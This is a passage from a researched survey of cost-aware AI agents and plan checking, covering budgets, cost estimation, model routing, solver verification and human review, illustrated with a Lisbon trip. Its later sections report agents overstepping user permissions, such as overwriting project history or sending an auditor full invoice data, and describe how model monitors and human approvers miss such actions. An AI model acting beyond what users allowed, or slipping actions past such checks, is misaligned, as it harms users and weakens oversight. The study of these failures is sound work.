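R is the reward for a right answer and λ is the weight given to cost. Under this rule, it is better to give up after spending little than to spend a lot and fail, and no answer justifies exceeding the budget.

The researchers then varied the budget. In 115 tasks, the agent needed deep research, which brought the total to about 322 units. The budgets for these tasks were 202, 370 and 644 units, so only the last two were large enough. In another 72 tasks, a search that used fewer units was enough, and the budgets were 90, 240 and 480. The table shows how often agents used deep research.

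| Tasks | Agent | Tight budget | Medium budget | Loose budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research needed | GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| Cheap search enough | GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cheap search enough | Claude Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 1.4% |
| Cheap search enough | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4% | 1.4% | 19.4% |

GPT-5.4 almost never bought the research it needed, even when it could afford it. Gemini bought more research when it had more money, but on tasks that didn't need it. The test measured overspending but didn't block it, and at the tight budget of 90 units, Claude Sonnet and Gemini spent 122 and 116 units on average.

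GPT-5.4's result may be due more to this set-up than to how the model weighs costs. It called no tools in 64% to 79% of its runs on the deep-research tasks. The researchers ran each task only once at each budget, and another prompt or harness might have produced more tool use.

An overall success rate would have hidden some of these mistakes. Wu and colleagues also ran a simple program that had access to the right answers and always bought deep research. It succeeded on 76.3% of all tasks but only 12.2% of those in the groups that reward saving. Developers should therefore measure performance separately on tasks that do and don't need an expensive tool.

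### Estimating the remaining cost

To decide whether to continue a task, an agent has to estimate what resources it still needs and whether it can still succeed. *BAGEN*, published by Lin and colleagues in June 2026, tested this by letting an agent finish a task and recording the resources it used. The study then replayed the record up to each turn and had the same model either give a lower and upper estimate of the resources still needed or declare the task impossible within the budget.

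They tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in four environments. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, Search-R1 has questions that need several searches, and SWE-bench has software bugs to fix. Warehouse simulates a company's stock, with limits on money, time and storage. Each model completed 64 runs on SWE-bench and 128 in each of the other environments.

Models that completed more tasks were not much better at estimating costs, with a correlation of about 0.35. On Search-R1, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded most often, at 75.8%, but only 23.1% of its estimated ranges contained the true remaining cost. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 71.1% of runs, and 36.5% of its ranges contained the true cost. The highest share of correct ranges for any model in any environment was 50.2%.

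In all 20 combinations of model and environment, models also underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That figure dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

For an assistant planning a trip to Lisbon, this could mean spending most of its ten minutes looking for a combination of flight and hotel that doesn't exist. It would then have little time left to tell the user or look for flights the evening before.

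### Stopping early

Despite these weaknesses, the estimates were useful. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had stopped at the model's first estimate that the task was impossible. This would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

These savings apply only to failed runs. If failed runs used 40% of all tokens, saving half of those tokens would cut the total by 20%. The figures also don't subtract the tokens an agent would use to make an estimate each turn.

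The benefit varied widely between environments:

| Environment | Tokens saved in failed runs, by model | False alarms, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0% to 19.4% | 2 |
| Sokoban | 10.8% to 48.0% | 15 |
| SWE-bench | 7.0% to 50.7% | 0 |
| Warehouse | 41.9% to 90.9% | 545 |

A false alarm is a turn in which the model declared a task impossible although the run succeeded. Nearly all the false alarms and the largest savings came from Warehouse. Warehouse tasks have no natural point of success or failure, so the researchers attached targets and limits to completed runs and made half of them unreachable. The SWE-bench results are better evidence for real work. In the SWE-bench sample, stopping early would have saved tokens with no false alarms.

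Whether to stop also depends on what success is worth. If a successful Lisbon search would be worth €20 to the user and the chance of success is 5%, continuing is worth €1 on average. The assistant should continue only if the remaining cost is below €1. What it has already spent doesn't matter, because stopping won't recover it.

Training helped models recognise impossible tasks more than it helped them predict resource use. After learning from examples, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly judged whether a Sokoban task was feasible about 90% of the time, up from 25.5%. With reinforcement learning as well, the ranges it predicted for resource use contained the true figure up to 47% of the time, compared with 10.5% before training. Models trained on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score on another.

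A simple calculation may be enough to predict some costs. In Warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the models with a rule that assumed spending would continue at its average rate so far. The models usually predicted storage use better than the rule, but the rule often predicted money use as well as the models did.

### When planning is worth its own cost

Planning uses tokens and time too. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, propose that an agent should write a new plan only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

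E[V(new plan) − V(old plan)] > C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

V is the reward the agent can expect if it follows a plan. C_tokens and C_latency are the penalties for computation and delay. C_noise is the harm from changing plans too often, which can make an agent abandon an approach before it has had time to work.

Making a new plan is clearly worthwhile if the planned flight to Lisbon sells out, because the old plan is then almost useless. If a hotel search returns the expected rooms, a new plan would probably repeat the old one.

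Paglieri and colleagues tested how often an agent should plan in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a search through a partly hidden network. They had Llama-3.3-70B write a new plan at every step, every few steps, or never. It did best in both environments when it planned every few steps. In the network, the agent that planned at every step turned back most often, which supports the idea that frequent replanning makes behaviour less stable. Telling models to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably, because they tended to plan either every time or not at all.

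The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to decide when to plan. It first learned from 1,024 recorded games that included plans. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for progress and penalized it for the tokens in each plan. The trained model scored 0.387 in Crafter, slightly above the untrained 70-billion-parameter model's 0.379, and wrote 85% fewer tokens. Without the recorded examples, a model trained to plan did worse than one trained not to.

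The comparison favours the small model because it was trained on the game and the large one wasn't. Both environments also stay the same until the agent acts, so the tests didn't measure the effect of delay. A fare can change while an assistant is planning, so unnecessary planning does more harm on a real trip than in these tests.

### Small models, large models and devices

A system can also save money by using a small model for easy steps and a large one for hard steps, a method called routing. Some routers choose one model for the whole task. Others choose again at every step, so a small model can contribute to tasks it couldn't complete alone. *TwinRouterBench* (2026) tests whether a cheaper model is good enough for a particular step by substituting it there and accepting the change if the whole run still succeeds in the same number of steps.

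The small model may run on the user's own device, where memory is the main constraint. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, or 3.5 gigabytes if developers compress each parameter to 4 bits. A model with 200 billion parameters would need about 100 gigabytes even at 4 bits, far more than a phone has. The context also takes up memory, and it grows with every tool result.

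In *Hera*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small router to choose between a 7-billion-parameter model on a local machine and a much larger one in the cloud. They first replayed the large model's successful runs, recorded the steps where the small model would have acted differently, and trained the router to send those steps to the cloud. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to prefer choices that led to success and, among choices about equally likely to succeed, those that led to fewer cloud calls.

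| Tasks | Success, local only | Success, cloud only | Success, Hera | Hera's cloud fees, share of cloud only | Hera's time, share of cloud only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household game | 48.6% | 90.9% | 86.1% | 34% | 61% |
| WebShop, simulated shop | 3.8% | 35.6% | 34.1% | 55% | 62% |
| AppWorld, everyday apps | 0.6% | 22.6% | 19.7% | 71% | 86% |

On average, Hera achieved 92.5% of the cloud model's success rate while using the cloud for 46.3% of steps. The savings were smallest on AppWorld, whose tasks most resemble the Lisbon request. The "device" was an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, so a phone would take longer.

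Poor routing can waste time. On AppWorld, choosing randomly between the small model and the cloud model at each step took 393 seconds per task, compared with 333 for the cloud model alone, and succeeded 5.4% of the time. The small model's bad steps probably created more work. FrugalGPT, which tries the small model first and uses the cloud model if the answer looks unreliable, cut cloud fees in all three environments but took longer than the cloud model alone in two of them. Trying a basic fare search first could also take longer, since each failure adds a wait.

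A newer system, RSI-Router, assigns models to kinds of work instead of judging every step separately. In *RSI-Router* (September 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the large model and Qwen3.5-9B as the small one. An AI agent studied records of earlier tasks, divided the tasks into recurring subtasks, and tried different assignments. It also wrote short instructions to help each model with its subtasks. In a software repair, for example, the large model might find and fix the fault while the small one checks the result.

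RSI-Router matched or beat the large model on all five benchmarks and cost less to run. It cut costs by 75% to 82% on household tasks, science experiments and online shopping, but by only 8% on software repairs and 18% on work in a computer terminal.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The search for good assignments produced several routers, and for each benchmark the researchers reported the cheapest one that matched the large model on the test tasks. Some routers may have matched it by luck, since each test had only 25 to 64 tasks. The figures also leave out the cost of the search, which a developer would recover only by running many similar tasks.

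When Li and colleagues had the small model, Qwen3.5-9B, judge whether each step was hard enough to need the large model's help, average performance was lower than with random choices on all five benchmarks. The small model was more useful for identifying the type of the next subtask, which doesn't require it to assess its own ability.

Privacy is another reason to keep some work on the device. In *PAAC* (2026), the device replaces sensitive details with labelled placeholders before it sends the task to a cloud model, and keeps a private record of what each placeholder stands for. The cloud model can then plan a payment without receiving the user's bank balance, though the label still reveals that the hidden value is a balance.

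## Can a plan be checked before it runs?

A program can reliably check a plan only against conditions that somebody has written down, such as a price limit. A second language model or the user may notice some of the faults that the program misses. But in tests published in 2025 and 2026, people approved many bad plans and dangerous actions, and language models used as checkers also missed some.

### From a request to a set of constraints

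A formal check begins by translating the request into conditions that a solver can process. One common type, the SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, looks for values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. If there are none, it can usually prove that none exist.

Suppose the user wants to stay two nights in Lisbon and the €600 has to cover both the return flight and the hotel. A search finds two flights, and rooms at €130 a night. A language model might then write:

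```
flight is A (€380, arrives 12:30) or B (€310, arrives 17:00)
room_price = 130
nights = 2
flight.arrives ≤ 14:00
flight.price + nights × room_price ≤ 600
```

With flight A, the trip costs 380 + 2 × 130 = €640, so the solver rejects it. Flight B lowers the total to €570 but lands two hours after the meeting starts, so no plan satisfies every condition.

A bare "no solution" wouldn't help the traveller, so a solver can also return the conflicting conditions. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) define two types of goal sets for this in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*. A minimal unsolvable subset is a group of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one would make the rest achievable. A minimal correction set is a group of goals whose removal makes the problem solvable, with none removed unnecessarily.

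In the Lisbon case, no plan can meet the budget, the two nights and the arrival time together, but dropping any one of them makes the request solvable. The three constraints form a minimal unsolvable subset, and dropping one is a minimal correction.

| Condition dropped | Plan the solver then finds | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| €600 limit | Flight A, two nights, €640 | Pays €40 more than planned |
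| Two nights | Flight A, one night, €510 | Goes home a day earlier |
| Arrival by 14:00 | Flight B, two nights, €570 | Misses the meeting |

All three corrections are equally valid to the solver, but the third defeats the purpose of the trip.

### Repairs that lose the user's intent

*An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes a factory assistant that addresses this problem. A language model matches the user's request to a formal description of what the machines can do, and an SMT solver looks for a plan. If there isn't one, another model uses the conflicting conditions to propose a change. The solver tries again after the user approves the change.

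The assistant handled all four solvable requests and correctly answered nine of ten questions about the machines. It fully diagnosed three of the four impossible requests. In five further cases, approved changes always led to a solvable problem.

One impossible request specified a drilling depth of 2 mm, but the drilling module accepted only 5 to 10 mm. The request also named a station that the conveyor couldn't reach. In two of five runs, the assistant suggested changing the destination to the station where the part already was. This made the problem solvable, but the new plan left out the transport the user had asked for.

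User approval prevents such a mistake only if the user notices what the change removes. The perfect score on the last five cases doesn't show that the plans preserved the user's original intent, because a case counted as a success if the system applied the change and the solver then found a plan.

A conversation about the conflicts might help users choose a better correction. Fouilhé and colleagues tested this in March 2026 with 131 people, who had to plan a family's afternoon without enough time for every activity. The main task had 19 goals worth different numbers of points. It had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections, too many to read through. One group chose questions from a fixed menu and received template answers. The other group could write their own questions, which language models translated for a formal system that calculated the answers.

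The second group rated its explanations as significantly more helpful, but its plans were hardly better. It averaged 20.8 out of 27 points, compared with 20.5 for the group with templates. About one person in seven reached the maximum in each group. Fouilhé and colleagues switched off the component that turns new wishes into formal goals, so the study didn't test whether users could add a missing condition by describing it.

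### Faults the solver cannot see

Suppose the user agrees to stay one night, which leaves €220 for the room. The assistant runs the solver to find the cheapest valid plan, and the solver picks a €55 room 30 kilometres from the client's office. The plan passes because no condition limits the distance.

A further condition would fix this:

```
distance(room, meeting) ≤ 3 km
```

But the user or the assistant has to think of a constraint before the solver can check it, and AM-Bench found that agents seldom ask about constraints that a request leaves out. The solver also can't detect a bad translation. If the language model applied the €600 limit only to the flight, the solver would approve the €640 trip.

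Formal descriptions also leave out details to keep the problem manageable. In Daneshi and colleagues' travel system, for example, only the booking agents have the budget and the hotel's check-in time. The researchers suggest that an agent that discovers such a detail could propose adding it to the formal description, so that the planner accounts for it next time.

### Should language models plan or only propose plans?

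Kambhampati and colleagues made an influential case for external checking in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They argued that language models are good at generating ideas for plans but can't reliably produce correct plans or verify their own. In an LLM-Modulo system, the two jobs are separate:

1. A language model proposes a plan.
2. External critics check it. They can include programs, formal verifiers and people.
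3. If they find a fault, the system describes it in a new prompt and the model tries again.
4. The system returns a plan only after it has passed the checks.

The model can also translate plans into the critics' notation, help users complete vague requests, and help experts write the formal descriptions that the critics use. Kambhampati argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that training a model on more plans isn't a substitute for this, because that training turns planning into approximate retrieval from memory.

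The loop can get good results from a weak planner. If each proposal has a 30% chance of being correct, independently of the others, at least one of five will be correct 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the time. If the critics accept every correct plan and reject every bad one, the loop would return a correct plan in 83% of cases and no plan in the other 17%. Real proposals aren't independent, since a model may repeat its mistake or learn from the critics' feedback. An accepted plan is also guaranteed to meet only the conditions that the critics check.

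Later models have undermined the claim that language models can't plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) tested language models and classical planners on 360 new tasks based on a recent planning competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best classical planner solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini did worse when the task descriptions used meaningless names, but it remained competitive with the best classical planners, so it must have relied on more than familiar words.

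Formal planners still help some models. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tests a system that combines language models with formal planning on four sets of problems from the PlanBench benchmark. With GPT-5.4, the system solved every problem in three sets and more than 90% in the fourth, far more than the model solved alone. With GPT-5 mini, it raised the average share of problems solved from 76.6% to 91.6%. But Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the system.

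The argument for external checks has held up better. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 competition tasks, and Corrêa needed a validation program to tell which plans were correct. The models also had a complete description of each problem, which a user asking for a trip to Lisbon doesn't supply.

### Travel plans, from TravelPlanner to TREK

In TravelPlanner, a benchmark from 2024, an agent has to search six travel databases and plan a trip of several days. The plan must meet the user's stated limits and common-sense rules. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early agent based on GPT-4 Turbo passed only 0.6% of the tasks, and that systems with formal solvers later scored far higher.

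By December 2025, *TriFlow* (2025) had reached 91.1% on the 180 validation tasks, matching or slightly exceeding FormalVerify, apparently a solver-based system. TriFlow used GPT-4o, which is only slightly newer than GPT-4 Turbo, so most of the improvement over the early agent probably came from the software around the model, which searched, planned and then revised the plan up to eight times. TriFlow still failed one in five of the hardest tasks.

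TREK, published in July 2026, is a harder successor with 800 tasks. Of these, 533 have a solution. The other 267 are impossible, so the agent should decline them and give the right reason. The travel data are synthetic, so a program can check every plan exactly. People also verified a reference answer for each task, and all of these answers get full marks.

GPT-5.6, the best of 15 agents, produced a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the solvable tasks. The median agent did so for 6.6%, and the worst for none. GPT-5.6 mostly failed on unstated needs implied by the request, such as the facilities required by a traveller with a disability. It met all of these needs in only 46.3% of the tasks that had them, but passed each of the other eight types of check at least 86.7% of the time.

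TREK's scoring program catches these failures because Qi and colleagues gave it a table of the facilities each type of traveller needs. An assistant with the same table could run the same check before booking. Identifying the requirements is therefore harder than checking them. Real needs also vary more than the table allows, since two travellers with disabilities may need different things.

*Trip+* (June 2026), a benchmark with multi-turn conversations, tests more than fixed requirements. A language model simulates the trip minute by minute and scores it for fatigue, rushed connections, exposure to bad weather and other discomforts. Agents often lost track of earlier requests or produced feasible plans that suited the traveller poorly. Such judgements are hard to write as constraints, but a model's score for fatigue is much harder to verify than a total price.

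### A second model as the checker

A second model can point out a problem that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a hotel being too far away, but it can be wrong about faults that a program would catch with certainty. Qi and colleagues avoided model judges for TREK because research has found that such judges favour longer answers and their own work, and change their verdicts when the prompt is reworded. The model judge in the Agent Planning Benchmark was also less accurate without a reference solution, which an assistant checking a new trip doesn't have.

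An imperfect checker can still be useful. If a share p of plans are good, and the checker accepts a share a of the good plans and b of the bad ones, then

share of accepted plans that are good = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

With p = 75%, a = 95% and b = 20%, the result is about 93%, so the checker cuts the share of bad plans from 25% to 7%. But if the planner and the checker tend to make the same mistakes, b will be higher. For example, two copies of the same model might both apply the €600 to the flight alone.

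*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Anthropic uses a model to check individual actions in Claude Code, its programming agent. Before a risky call runs, the checker reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. A quick first pass flags suspicious calls, and a slower second pass reconsiders them. The checker doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get a dangerous action approved.

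Together, the two passes blocked 0.4% of harmless calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, it might treat a request to clean up a set of code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

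The checker doesn't receive tool results either, which protects it from hostile text but limits what it can verify. If a call to book room R-204 doesn't include the price, this kind of checker can't detect that the trip will cost €640, but a program that adds up the prices can.

### Reviewing the whole plan

The user is the only checker who knows what they meant by the request. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes between previewing a whole plan and confirming a single step, which expose different faults.

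| | Plan review | Approval of a single action |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before the work begins | Just before a tool call |
| What the user sees | All the steps, often with estimated details | One step, with exact details if the prompt includes them |
| What it may reveal | A hotel far from the meeting | The wrong departure city |
| What it may miss | A fare that rises later | A total that exceeds the budget |

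Approving a plan also doesn't ensure that the agent will follow it, since agents often depart from their plans.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports that people are not very good at detecting bad plans. In the study, 248 people received six tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, each with a plan written by GPT-3.5. Three of the plans were good and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plans, and everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result.

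Most people trusted whatever plan they saw. Depending on the task and the group, 75% to 97% of people judged the good plans correctly, but only 3% to 27% judged the flawed ones correctly.

That was sometimes reasonable, because a flawed plan could still work. The flawed plan for the credit card payment led to the right result in 78% of runs where nobody intervened. But the plan for a currency exchange put two trades into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. This plan never worked without edits, yet at least 80% of the people who couldn't edit it still trusted it.

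Editing improved the currency plan slightly but made the good plans worse, and average plan quality fell a little. The study by He and colleagues used an old model. Newer planners may make fewer such mistakes, though the remaining ones might be harder to spot.

Explanations can help people judge a plan, but sometimes only because they include the answer. In a study by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, 30 people judged whether plans were correct in a puzzle about a robot moving balls between rooms. On average, they judged 1.52 out of two plans correctly without explanations and 1.76 with them. But the explanations, which participants read before deciding, included whether the plan was correct. An assistant that detected that its plan was wrong could correct it without asking the user.

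Showing people how an agent reached its result can mislead them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the finished work of a web-browsing agent. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. Of three designs, participants caught the most errors with a list of the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process.

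The researchers then built an interface that also showed the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident that the answer was right. With so few participants, the test could have missed a modest improvement. For the Lisbon trip, a line such as "Assumes that the €600 covers only the flight" would at least show the user what to check.

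Users may not read longer explanations. In the interview study *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners skipped the reasoning that agents displayed or gave up on it because there was too much.

### Approving one action at a time

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and it warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

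A perfectly careful user would approve 93% of the prompts if 93% of them were for harmless actions, so the approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped paying attention. To measure attention, a test has to include actions that people should reject.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate and describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's model checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only six commands that the model missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

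Fatigue explains only part of this. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so they missed most of them even when fresh. But they were working in a test environment and might have taken more care with their own files. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt less. It has made the model checker the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

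Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely, but a plan also contains more to object to. If users had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 steps (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Users may also reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds.

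An approval prompt can also leave out the reason to refuse. After the assistant has bought the €380 flight, it might ask, "Book two nights for €260?" The price looks acceptable on its own, but it brings the trip to €640. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts would reveal such problems. In its main example, the user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent attaches a file built from the full invoices.

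They divided 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different approval screen. Everyone judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
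| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but after adjustment the 95% interval ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. People with the best screen still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, and a user who rarely sees an unsafe request would probably be less alert.

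The combined effect of a plan's steps also has to be correct. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents come from, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For the Lisbon booking, a program could simply add the hotel's price to the flight's and show "This brings the trip to €640. Your limit is €600."

Users could avoid many approval prompts by setting rules in advance, but this didn't protect them better in one study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software jobs supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of those seven. The rate was about 20 percentage points lower among people who first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action.

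The second group chose "ask" for 81% of its rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions it was asked about. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 88% of the people who were asked about each action separately also allowed it.
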